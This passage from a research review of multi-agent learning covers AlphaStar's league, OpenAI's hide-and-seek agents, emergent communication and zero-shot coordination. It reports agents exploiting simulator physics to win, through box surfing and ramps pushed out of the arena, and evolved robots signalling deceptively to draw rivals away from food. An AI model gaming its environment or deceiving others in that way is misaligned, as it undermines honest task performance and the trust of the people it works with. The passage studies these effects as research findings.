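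Each agent played about 450,000 games, which would take a person more than four years without a break. The reward for picking up the enemy flag started large and later shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them score both doubled. At about the same time, agents began to defend their home base more often. They also learned to wait in the enemy base for the flag to reappear, a tactic that human players know well. Nobody had rewarded these behaviours directly. Some individual neurons came to track facts such as whether a teammate had the flag.

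Forty people experienced in such games then played in mixed tournaments with the agents, on maps that neither group had seen. A team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two people. The agents also cooperated with unfamiliar human teammates. A person beat a pair of agents only with an agent as a teammate, and then in only 5% of games.

The tournament favoured the agents in some ways. The human players had only two practice games, then played seven matches with changing partners and could not talk to each other. Agents hit 80% of the opponents they tried to tag and reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 48% and 559 milliseconds for people. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level, the agents still won more often than people did, but by a smaller margin. People did, though, see a sharper image and have finer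 controls.

Two professional game testers did better by studying the agents. On one fixed, complicated map, they learned the agents' preferred routes, drew diagrams and coordinated by voice, and after six hours they could win consistently. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time. So the agents were strong on average, but people with time to prepare could find weaknesses, at least when the map stayed the same.

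The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. Agents trained by self-play with only the final result as a reward learned nothing. The simplest way to compare the rest is a test without opponents, in which two copies of an agent fetch as many flags as they can in an unfamiliar maze:

| Training method | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with the game's standard points as rewards | 9 |
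| The same rewards, but with a population | 14 |
| Population with evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works on a fast and a slow timescale | 37 |

The population and the evolved rewards both helped, but the largest single improvement came from a better network. This test measures navigation and cooperation, not fighting, so the relative contributions may be different in the full game. Jaderberg and colleagues say the method's limits include greedy selection and the difficulty of keeping a population diverse.

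### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and fight an opponent whose moves they can only partly see. It has many strategies that beat one another in a circle. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the game. AlphaStar's population is a league of opponents with different roles. Unlike in the Capture the Flag population, good agents do not overwrite bad ones.

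Every agent first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. The league then trained twelve agents by reinforcement learning for 44 days, on 32 of Google's specialised chips each. It regularly saved frozen copies of them as new opponents, nearly 900 in all. The twelve had three roles:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three factions, had to beat everybody.
- Three main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses. They were allowed to have weaknesses of their own.
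- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

Whenever the league saved a copy of a main exploiter, it reset the exploiter to the imitation stage so that the exploiter could look for a different weakness. A league exploiter had a 25% chance of being reset.

Main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents. In another 50% they met past members of the league, and the remaining 15% went to old opponents they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters. Choosing past opponents evenly would waste many games on ones the agent always beats, so the league used

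probability of meeting opponent B ∝ (1 − chance of beating B)ᵖ

where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time (invented numbers). The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games against them. This matters because a rare strategy that beats the agent every time barely affects its average result, so an agent that trained only for a good average could ignore it.

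A smaller experiment with one map and one faction measured forgetting by recording an agent's win rate against whichever of its past versions it did worst against. This win rate averaged 46% with self-play alone and 71% with half self-play and half weighted past opponents. The two agents' ratings were almost the same, 1,519 and 1,540, so ratings alone would not have revealed the forgetting. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

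In the full league, the researchers counted about three million rock-paper-scissors triples that included at least one exploiter, with each agent beating the next at least 70% of the time. They counted only about 200 among main agents alone. The gap is partly due to the league having many more exploiters than main agents, but newer main agents did consistently beat older ones.

For the final test, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public server, with 30 games for each faction. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three and ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 active players on the European server. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes it as the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without game restrictions. AlphaStar was still limited to 22 distinct actions in five seconds, saw the map through a limited camera, and played on four maps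 against people who had agreed to take part. A professional player who co-authored the paper judged these conditions fair. Because its opponents did not know who they were facing, the test did not measure whether someone could learn to beat AlphaStar through repeated play, as testers had done with the Capture the Flag agents.

AlphaStar also relied heavily on human data. Imitating human play was enough to place it above 84% of players. In the smaller experiment, agents that learned without any human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 936 for imitation alone. The league improved on human strategies very effectively, but Vinyals and colleagues found no sign that it could have discovered them without human data.

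### Population methods in 2025 and 2026

Today's most prominent reinforcement learning projects train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, note that population-based training has been little used for this so far. They used it to train eight copies of a model with four billion weights on logic puzzles. Each copy ran on four graphics processors for 66 hours, for a total of about 2,100 processor-hours.

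In this system, the copying rule is more cautious because test scores for language models are noisy and frequent copying would make the population too uniform. A model changes only if it is in the bottom quarter. If it is moderately behind the best model, it keeps its weights and changes its settings. If it is far behind, it copies the weights of a stronger model, takes about half of that model's settings and then mutates the result. Because models with different settings train at different speeds, the system compares them after equal amounts of running time.

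| Average accuracy on the test puzzles | Well-tuned starting settings | Poor starting settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 75.40% | 40.87% |
| Population, copying only | 77.73% | 70.07% |
| Population, copying and mutation | 77.59% | 76.40% |

With good settings, the gain was small. There was almost no gain when comparing the models that had done best in validation, which scored 78.12% with a population and 78.00% without. With poor settings, the separate models improved at first and then got much worse, while the population recovered, mostly through copying, as in the toy problem of 2017. The eight models in each population copied from one another, so their results are not independent, and the two-point gain with good settings could be partly luck. The recovery with poor settings is too large to explain that way, which suggests that the method is most useful when nobody knows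 the right settings yet. Xu and colleagues also report higher averages for populations than for separate training on three other sets of tasks, two of which involved using software tools.

Other teams use a language model to choose the settings. *LLMZero* (2026) does this one trial at a time and describes combining the method with population-based training as a natural next step. In a preliminary attempt at such a combination, Xu and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the prompt and the choice of model.

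Researchers have also used self-play to train language models. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models to play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. By the project's own measurements, this improved their performance by up to 10% across eight reasoning tests, more than imitating 25,000 expert games did. Training against fixed opponents failed, because a model can learn the habits of an opponent that never changes. *GameSmith* (2026) aims to scale up this kind of training with artificially generated games, which would give the models new rules to learn as well as new opponents.

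## Can competition between agents alone produce tools and tactics?

AlphaStar's agents learned to imitate people before they began to compete. A harder test of competition is to start agents with random behaviour and reward none of the skills the researchers hope to see.

### How rivals create tasks for each other

An agent that practises alone has nothing left to learn once it has mastered its task. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* with a one-player game of placing black stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to line the edge of the board, learning stops. Adding a second player who places white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

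A curriculum in machine learning is a sequence of tasks, usually chosen by a researcher. Leibo and colleagues call the sequence an autocurriculum when the learners generate it themselves by adapting to one another. In an invented example, a defender can build a wall or run away. Against an attacker who cannot climb, the defender gets 1 point for building the wall and 0 for running. Once the attacker learns to climb, building the wall gets −1 and running becomes the better choice, even though the scoring rules are the same.

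Competition also changes how agents explore. A lone learner must sometimes give up reward to try unfamiliar actions, whereas an agent with an adapting rival reaches unfamiliar situations simply by pursuing reward, because the rival keeps changing which actions earn it.

Leibo and colleagues do not expect every game to work this way. The challenges may repeat, as in rock-paper-scissors cycles of self-play. In a game with few strategies, the players should settle near a Nash equilibrium. Go has so many strategies that self-play kept finding new ones. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several opening patterns that human experts use, then dropped some of them for new variations.

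### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers among randomly placed walls, rooms, boxes and ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

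At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents lost points for straying too far from the play area, but they earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp. They learned by reinforcement learning and self-play, and went through six phases:

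| New behaviour | Side | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing and running away | both | early in training |
| Pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them to make a shelter | hiders | about 25 million |
| Moving a ramp to the shelter and jumping in | seekers | about 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the play area before building | hiders | about 110 million |
| Climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter | seekers | about 380 million |
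| Locking all the boxes before building | hiders | later still |

The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away. Riding a box, which they called box surfing, worked because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it was not standing on the ground, and if it gripped the box beneath it, the box moved too. A person could not move this way, so box surfing is both a tactic and an exploit of the simulator.

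OpenAI describes other exploits in its account of the experiment. Before it added a penalty for leaving the play area, some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Other hiders abused the contact physics to push ramps out of the arena. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle.

The sequence also depended on the amount of training data used for each update. The standard set-up used 64,000 short stretches of play and took about 34 hours to reach the phase in which hiders locked the ramps. With 8,000 or 16,000 stretches, the agents did not reach that phase in the number of games allowed.

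### Competition compared with curiosity

Researchers can also encourage exploration by rewarding curiosity. Baker and colleagues tested one version, which counts how often an agent has been in each state and rewards it for reaching rare ones. When the count covered only the positions of the boxes, agents moved boxes to new places. When it covered everything an agent could observe, they had less meaningful contact with the objects, probably because almost any movement in a large world leads to a state the agent has not seen before. In competition, by contrast, moving a box helps a hider only if it blocks a seeker's view.

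OpenAI concluded that competition would scale better than curiosity as worlds become more complex. Its comparison of the two supports this, but only for one world and a few kinds of curiosity, and it relied partly on people judging which behaviour looked purposeful.

The team therefore also gave the trained agents five new tasks, and compared them with agents pretrained by curiosity and agents that started from scratch:

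- In three tasks, the hide-and-seek agents learned slightly faster than both of the others. They had to find and lock a box and then return to the start, lock several boxes in the right order, or put boxes on marked spots.
- In a task that required them to remember how many objects had moved each way, they did slightly worse than the curious agents.
- When they had to build a shelter around an object, they reached the same final score as the others but learned slightly more slowly.

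The last result is surprising because these agents had built shelters in millions of games. OpenAI attributes it to the agents' skills being entangled with the situation in which they learned them. The network could reuse some of what it had learned about perceiving objects, but it could not easily apply its shelter-building skill to another task. Someone who had watched only the games would have thought the agents much more capable.

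### Robots that signalled with lights

Competition can also shape communication, and researchers have varied the conditions more systematically in this area. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved colonies of ten small robots, mostly in simulation. Food and poison both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. It gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost points at the same rate at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light without losing points. Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food risked being crowded out.

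The genome encoded the 30 connection weights of a tiny neural network. The team bred 100 colonies for 500 generations and ran each of four conditions 20 times:

| Colony members | What the team selected | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| genetically identical | the best colonies | honest signals: near the food in 12 runs, near the poison in 8 |
| genetically identical | the best individuals | similar honest signals |
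| unrelated | the best colonies | similar honest signals |
| unrelated | the best individuals | deceptive signals: light far from the food |

In the first three conditions, colonies with lights found food more efficiently than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled, but in the fourth they did worse. When colony members were genetically identical, a robot that helped another to feed was helping copies of its own genome. When the team selected whole colonies, a robot also benefited from its neighbours' success. In the fourth condition, the robots were unrelated and selected individually, so a robot that helped others gained nothing and lost space at the food.

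The deceived robots were still attracted to blue light in 17 of the 20 runs. Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots emitted light at random at first. In their account, robots gathered at the food, so more blue light came from there, and approaching it helped robots find food. Lighting up elsewhere became useful only after robots were attracted to blue light, because it then drew competitors away from the food.

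Lehman and colleagues describe competing robots that evolved to signal blue at the poison after others had evolved to associate blue light with food. According to the original paper, the deceivers lit up far from the food. Signalling specifically at the poison was mostly a warning. Among the identical robots that the team selected by colony, eight populations signalled this way, and seven of them also avoided blue light.

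Populations could also get stuck with a less effective honest signal. In those colonies, signalling at food gave an average score of about 260, compared with 197 for signalling at poison, but no population switched in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed what it used blue to signal, while the others still responded in the old way, would have ruined the colony's communication.

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tracked competition between unrelated, individually selected robots over time. The robots' random lights revealed the most information about the food in generation 16. Selection then favoured robots that dimmed their lights near food, and after 52 generations they were much less likely to emit light near food than near poison. Staying dark near food while lighting up elsewhere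 can count as concealment or as deception.

But the robots never hid the information completely. As the lights became less informative, other robots responded less to them, so a robot lost less by lighting up near the food. This weakened the pressure to hide, and the autocurriculum levelled off after roughly 50 to 100 generations. By the end, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time.

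Lehman and colleagues add that some competing robots still lit up after finding food but drove behind it, where the others could not see them. Their only source for this is a personal communication, so it deserves less weight than the dimming. None of this requires an intention to mislead. *After 150 years of watching*, an article on animal behaviour and robots, points out that functional deception can arise at low levels of complexity. It proposes comparing how complex the deception is and in how many contexts it works. A network of 30 weights can deceive in only a few contexts.

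### An ecology without a score

In these experiments, the researchers still decided what counted as success. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) used no score in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Their agents lived on a grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells and needed water, energy and biomass, the material their bodies were made of. An agent that had collected enough could make a mutated copy of itself. The largest populations exceeded 60,000 agents, each with its own neural network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights and no memory. Runs lasted up to two million steps.

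Every agent could sense its own condition and the resources in its cell. Some also had a compass that showed which way they were facing, and some could see a seven-by-seven patch of cells. The agents could rest, turn, step forward, eat, drink and reproduce, and in some experiments they could also attack.

In a world with sea on one side and land on the other, agents without a compass wandered ashore, could not find their way back, and died of thirst. Their bodies left biomass on the beach, so less and less remained in the water, and the population starved. In one typical run it was extinct after 185,000 steps. With a compass, some lineages learned to walk inland, eat the remains and return to the water, which the researchers call mining. In a typical run, mining began after about 150,000 steps and had cleared the beach by 200,000. This was an autocurriculum in which earlier agents, by dying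 on land, changed the landscape and so created both the shortage and the opportunity for later ones.

Mining depended heavily on the size of the world. When agents had a compass, mining appeared in all four runs at each of the three largest sizes, in three of four runs on a grid 128 cells wide, and in two of four on a grid 64 cells wide, where three populations died out. Without a compass, it appeared in one run out of 20. Another set of 192 runs compared grids 128 and 512 cells wide. Mining emerged at about six times the rate in the larger world, and populations went extinct at a twenty-fifth of the rate.

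On a grid 256 cells wide, populations that began with 128 agents discovered mining as often as those that began with 8,192, because food supplies brought them all to a similar size within 50,000 steps. More food supported a larger lasting population, which made mining more reliable.

Bejjani and colleagues argue that large worlds have different dynamics from a collection of small ones. They compared 4 large worlds with 16 medium and 64 small ones, keeping the total area and the total number of starting agents the same. All the large worlds developed mining and none died out, while the small ones often failed. This rules out the idea that size only smooths out random fluctuations. But a simpler mechanism may explain the sixfold increase in the rate at which worlds developed mining. Each large world had 16 times the area of a small one, so it had far more mutations that could produce mining,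 and a successful lineage could then spread.

Vision helped agents to forage. On an ocean grid 512 cells wide, sighted populations averaged about 16,300 agents and blind ones 7,300. Sighted agents moved less, ate more, and attacked a third as often, but made 0.75 kills per attack, compared with 0.38 for blind agents. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of specialised predation. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for mining, because one attack killed every agent in a block of nine cells, and blind agents tended to crowd together. On a grid 128 cells wide, blind agents made more kills per attack than sighted ones.

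### How much did the designers supply?

Baker and colleagues provided the ramp and other objects of useful shapes, gave the agents a way to lock them, and gave the hiders time to build. Some of these choices mattered a great deal. Learning took far more games when each agent had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team, or when there were fewer long boxes. When the layouts varied less, the agents went through fewer phases, and hiders sometimes just carried a box around as a shield.

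The results of the ecological simulations also depended on design. Without a compass, mining was rare on the beach, although it evolved in three of four runs on an island. With a compass, it evolved in every run on an island or an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads back to water. It evolved in only five of eight runs on two terrains where no such simple rule works. Halving the damage from an attack made attacks much rarer, and populations grew. Agents with a field of view of three by three cells did hardly better than blind agents.

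Competition alone can't produce tools and tactics, if "alone" means without a world that makes them possible. But the designers didn't build in the tactics themselves. Nobody at OpenAI planned box surfing, and nobody told the robots whether blue should mean food or poison. Through competition, the agents found uses for what their world contained, and each use made the next one worthwhile.

Baker and colleagues accept that their world limits the available strategies and that agents would probably not get beyond the six phases unless the world were changed. They argue that researchers can extend the simulator, and that richer worlds should produce more phases and skills that transfer better. In support, they report that agents also learned to use tools in several variants of the game with other objects and goals.

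The 2025 simulations support only part of this. Larger worlds made mining more reliable but did not lead to a long series of further inventions. In the typical run, the population changed little between steps 200,000 and 2 million. On the largest grid, biomass built up again at the ends of the beach and some groups evolved mining a second time, which is closer to a cycle than to progress. Agents with memory, or a world with more to build, might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

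Other researchers let the world change along with the agents. In a laser tag game in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a method called MAESTRO chose the mazes as well as the opponents. The mazes gained walls as training went on. They also grew larger at first, then shrank once the opponents were good enough that close encounters were the harder test. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) goes further and claims that a contest between an attacker and a team of defenders produces an endless stream of new worlds. However, its curve of rising skill illustrates the general trend and does not plot data from any single run, so it is poor evidence for how long such a contest can keep going.

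## What happens when populations that developed apart are brought together?

In the experiment by Floreano and colleagues, colonies of identical robots came to use blue light near food in 12 runs and near poison in 8. Either habit worked within its own colony. Nobody moved robots between colonies, but given these counts, two colonies chosen at random would use blue light the same way only 49% of the time.

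Other researchers have tested such meetings directly by training several groups from different random starting points, with no contact between them, and then letting members of different groups meet. They can let the agents keep learning, to see whether one group's habits prevail or the habits blend, or stop the learning first, to see whether the habits work with strangers at all. Testing an agent with partners from a separate training run is called cross-play.

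### The odds of a match

A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if everyone involved shares it. Driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right, as long as everyone drives on the same side.

Suppose there are k equally good conventions and each isolated group settles on one at random. Two groups will settle on the same one with probability 1/k, which is 50% with two options and 10% with ten. If cooperation depends on n separate conventions, the chance that all of them match is (1/k)ⁿ. For five conventions with two options each, that chance is 1 in 32.

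Languages are conventions of this kind. Ten symbols can stand for ten objects in 10!, or 3,628,800, different ways. Two groups with randomly chosen codes will, on average, use the same symbol for one object in ten, so a listener from one group can do no better than guess what the other group's symbols mean. More training within each group cannot help, because its members already understand each other perfectly. For the two groups to understand each other, either something must make one convention more likely than the rest, or the groups must learn from each other.

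### Why two agents can succeed without a common language

Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, trained pairs of agents to play a game with pictures. Each agent saw a random half of an image containing one coloured shape, together with ten captions. The two agents exchanged binary messages, which had no meaning in advance, and then both had to pick the caption that described the whole image. The researchers rewarded the pair for how much its guesses improved after the exchange.

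Two agents trained only with each other did well together, but when each played with a copy of itself, success fell to 10%, the level the researchers give for guessing. Each agent had developed its own code, or idiolect, for sending messages. Its partner could understand this code, but the agent itself could not, since training had never required it to.

In communities of three, four, five, eight or ten agents, this gap disappeared. Agents understood copies of themselves as well as they understood their partners, so the community had one language. Larger communities did not need more practice per agent. Regardless of size, communities took between 150,000 and 200,000 games per agent to reach an average success rate of 75%.

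Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues found the same effect in a game that involves movement (*From Grunts to Grammar*, 2025). Two agents on a five-by-five grid each knew the value of only one of two items, and they had to pick up the more valuable one at the same moment. They could not see each other, but each could send one of four symbols at every step.

| Training | Success with a partner | Success with a copy of itself | Similarity of messages |
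|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, only with each other | 98.7% | 6.5% | 0.22 |
| Two agents, sometimes with copies of themselves | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.60 |
| Three agents, only with one another | 97.7% | 94.4% | 0.53 |

The last column measures how often two agents send the same symbols in the same situation. Adding a third agent, or having agents practice with themselves, was enough to produce a shared language. An agent with only one partner has just one foreign code to learn, but with several partners, settling on a common code is probably easier than learning each partner's.

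The two experiments used different games, learning methods and kinds of message, which makes the result more convincing than either experiment would alone. The result also means that a pair that succeeds 98.7% of the time may have no language that a third party could learn. But Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues recovered the positions and values of items from the messages better than chance, so the symbols carried information.

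### What contact does to two languages

Graesser and colleagues then brought separately trained communities together and let them keep learning. In the basic version, they joined two communities of ten agents, and each pair of agents from different communities had a one in five chance of being linked. Linked agents played together, while agents with no link to the other community could learn its language only through their neighbours.

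After 200,000 games, agents that had never played each other succeeded more often when the communities mixed more. The success rate was 65.6% when games between the communities were twice as frequent as games within them, and 52.4% when they were half as frequent. A single community needed long training to average 75%, so 65.6% is closer to full understanding than it would seem if compared with 100%.

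With the higher rate of mixing, success between the communities rose with the number of links until about 20% of the possible links existed. Success was 42.1% with 10% of the links, 51.1% with 15%, and 65.6% with 20%. It hardly changed after that, at 66.7% with 50% and 66.3% with 75%.

Graesser and colleagues emphasise that even agents with no foreign partners learned the new common language. There can't have been many such agents, because with ten possible foreign links and a one in five chance of each, only about 11% would have none. The finding that two agents can understand each other without having met rests on many more cases.

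When the two communities differed in size, the larger one's language replaced the smaller one's. The researchers kept one community at ten agents and varied the other from three to ten. To trace the ancestry of the final language, they had agents from before the contact play with agents from after it. Agents that spoke the larger community's old language understood the final one almost perfectly, while agents that spoke the smaller community's old language performed close to chance.

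This outcome is unsurprising because the set-up gave the minority far more reason to change. Half of all games in this experiment were between agents from different communities. When a community of ten met a community of three, these games made up about 89% of a minority agent's games but only 35% of a majority agent's.

When the communities were equal or nearly equal in size, the final language resembled both ancestors, though neither closely, and was simpler. Graesser and colleagues compare it to a creole, a language that grows out of contact between others. They measure simplicity by the entropy of an agent's messages, which is how unpredictably it chooses among different ways to express the same state. Lower entropy shows that the agents varied their messages less, but it doesn't measure grammar, so the resemblance to human creoles is loose.

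In another version, five communities of five agents each formed a chain in which only neighbours had contact. Agents from neighbouring communities understood each other almost as well as agents from the same community did, but the communities at the two ends of the chain could not communicate at all. Doubling the size of the middle community made its neighbours' languages more alike and the outermost communities less intelligible to each other. When every community had contact with every other, the differences disappeared. Dialects of human languages often form similar chains, in which speakers understand each other less the farther apart they live.

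Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues built a comparable structure from 15 single agents in a ring, each training only with its two neighbours. When the agents also practised with copies of themselves, success and the similarity of their messages declined gradually with distance around the ring, and agents could still cooperate to some extent with others they had never trained with. Without that practice, there was no common language, and an agent's messages could resemble those of a more distant agent more than those of its own partner. This is probably because an agent's two neighbours never play each other, so the ring can alternate between two codes almost all the way round. That pattern is impossible in a group of three where everyone plays everyone.

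### Strangers who get no chance to learn

Populations that keep learning after they meet eventually come to understand each other. Cooperating with a stranger at the first attempt, which researchers call zero-shot coordination, is much harder. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

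| Plan | Score with a copy of itself | Score with a separately trained agent that has the same kind of plan |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one of the nine 1-point levers and stick to it | 1 | 1/9, or about 0.11 |
| Pick the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In one game, two agents score only if they choose the same lever, and every lever pays 1 except one that pays slightly less. Self-play teaches an agent to choose one of the levers that pay 1, because the agent can always match its own choice. Two agents trained separately this way both score 1 in training but almost always fail when they meet. The sensible choice is the slightly worse lever, because it is the only one a stranger can identify, but training for the best team score would never select it.

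Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method called other-play. The designer first lists the symmetries of the game, which are ways of relabelling its parts that leave the game itself unchanged. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected score of two partners' strategies. Other-play maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all the symmetries φ, where φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy after relabelling. In practice, the computer shuffles the labels separately for each player before every training game. An agent that always picks "lever 3" then finds that its partner's lever 3 is usually a different one, and loses. Shuffling the nine equal levers does nothing to the tenth, so the agent learns to pick that.

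The team tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players must lay each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on limited hints from one another. Agents trained by self-play invent secret codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the first card from the left, which an unfamiliar partner would take as a hint about blue cards.

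Other-play shuffles the five colours, which are interchangeable, so a code that depends on blue stops working. Agents that Hu and colleagues trained this way scored higher with separately trained partners than self-play agents did. In a preliminary test, they also scored higher with people.

Other-play does not remove all conventions. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) found that agents trained with it tend to hint at a card's rank to mean that the partner should play it, and the partner often does so without knowing the card's colour. Shuffling leaves this habit intact because ranks are not interchangeable, since a 1 has to be played before a 2. To train agents with an equivalent habit based on colour, the same researchers had to reward every colour hint at first, and the results still varied from run to run.

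To use other-play, a designer must know the task's symmetries in advance, which is easy for playing cards and hard for traffic or conversation. The guarantee that Hu and colleagues prove applies only when the partner's designer has also chosen other-play. Other-play is the best rule for independent designers to agree on, but an agent trained with it may still fail with a partner that follows private conventions.

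### Drawings that strangers can read

Other-play makes agents ignore arbitrary labels. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) had agents communicate through sketches, which need not be arbitrary. One agent sketched an image using 20 straight strokes, and another had to use the sketch to pick the matching image out of ten. The two agents saw different examples of the same thing, such as two handwritten sevens, so copying an image exactly did not help.

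Kim trained 16 separate groups at each size and stopped training each one when its members reached a fixed rate of understanding one another. He then tested each group's sketches on each of the other groups, which gives 240 combinations. A random guess would succeed 10% of the time.

| Images | Agents per group | Success within the group | Success with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 95% | 22.9% |
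| Handwritten digits | 256 | 95% | 89.8% |
| Small photographs of ten kinds of object | 1 | 60% | 15.7% |
| Small photographs of ten kinds of object | 64 | 60% | 46.0% |

An agent trained alone learned to read its own drawings, but other agents understood them only slightly better than chance. Outside agents understood the largest groups' drawings of digits almost as well as members did. The gap was larger for drawings of photographs.

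Kim attributes the improvement to visual resemblance. He had a computer make reference sketches that only had to look like the images, and compared the agents' sketches with these. The larger the group, the closer its sketches were to the reference. Individual agents whose sketches were closer were also better understood by strangers, with correlations between distance and success of −0.50 to −0.74. An agent with many partners cannot rely on any one partner's quirks, and what the partners have in common is the image. Resemblance plays the same role here as the lever that stands out in the lever game.

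As groups grew, sketches by members of the same group differed more, while sketches from different groups differed less. Understanding between groups improved much more slowly when one artist drew for many readers, or one reader learned from many artists, than when there were many of both. Larger networks didn't bring a comparable gain either.

The effect held with fewer or more strokes, with five images to choose from, and with photographs of faces. But although the groups had developed separately, they all had the same type of network, training images and training method. The sketches also still looked highly abstract to people. The "resemblance" may therefore be partly specific to this type of network, and testing groups built from different types would show how much.

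### Imitation and newcomers

In all these experiments, the shared language was a by-product of the need to succeed. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) also encouraged it directly. Their agents took turns naming one object in a scene with a single symbol from a vocabulary of 100. After each game, the listener adjusted its network to become more likely to use the symbol it had just heard.

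With imitation, two agents in a population of ten chose the same symbol for the same scene 94% of the time on one set of images, compared with 54% without it. Success was above 99% in both cases. On the three other sets, imitation raised agreement by 14 to 17 percentage points and lowered success by up to about one point. Agreement was between 91% and 92% in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents.

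When half of the agents only spoke and the other half only listened, success on the first set of images was still 98%, but the speakers agreed with each other less than 2% of the time. Each listener had learned every speaker's private code. Like the pairs that could not understand themselves, these agents succeeded without a shared language.

This study tested how quickly a newcomer learns a population's language, not what happens when isolated groups meet. The researchers trained populations of 100 agents with different amounts of imitation, then added one untrained agent and counted how many games it needed to understand the language. It needed about 10,000 on average where the population had not imitated and fewer than 5,000 where it had imitated most. Part of the reason is that imitating populations use fewer symbols. On the first set of images, about four symbols made up 95% of everything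 they said, compared with nearly 14 without imitation. A few vague words were enough because those images showed only two objects. Such a small vocabulary might be a handicap in a task that required finer distinctions.

Isolation can also mean evolving each agent alone. In a 2026 study of simulated chemotaxis, in which agents steer by the concentration of a chemical, researchers optimised agents individually and then put clones together in a group. The clones varied in their behaviour, and the group did worse in later evolutionary stages. Selection had tested only how well an agent did by itself, so it could favour behaviour that hinders a group.

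### Islands in genetic algorithms

Engineers who use genetic algorithms often isolate populations on purpose. In an island model, they split one population into several smaller ones, called islands, which evolve separately. Occasionally, a few individuals migrate to another island, where they compete and recombine with the population already there.

Dividing a population into islands is meant to slow the spread of early winners. In a single population of 100, the descendants of the fast copier described earlier needed seven rounds to become the majority. Suppose the same 100 individuals are split into four islands of 25, arranged in a ring, and every 20 rounds each island sends one copy of its best individual to the next. The fast copier takes over its own island even sooner, within five rounds, but it reaches the second island only after 20 rounds, the third after 40 and the fourth after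 60.

The other islands keep improving their own solutions during that time. By round 60, the fourth island may have produced a better solution than the newcomer, which then fails to spread. In a single population, the ancestors of that better solution would have died out long before. Isolation protects lines of descent that start slowly, which a greedy method such as population-based training tends to lose.

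Migration repairs the main weakness of small populations, which is that they easily lose useful genes by chance. In the six-bit example, a migrant from another island could have brought the 1 in the third place that every starting string lacked. If the engineer sets the migration rate too high, the islands behave like one population, and if the rate is too low, they behave like separate runs.

Island models suit problems in which an individual's score does not depend on its neighbours. An antenna works equally well whichever designs surround it, so the computer can compare a migrant fairly with the locals, and isolation produces useful variety. But a signalling robot's score depends on the robots around it, and colonies kept apart can develop incompatible signals. If a robot that used blue for poison joined a colony that used blue for food, it would mislead the others and be misled by them,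 however well its own colony had done.

### Conventions among language models

The agents described so far began with random weights. Language models begin with tendencies learned from human text, so even groups that have never interacted have much in common.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents chose a name from the same list without seeing each other's choice. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own recent games and was not told that it belonged to a larger group. Each group still settled on a single name.

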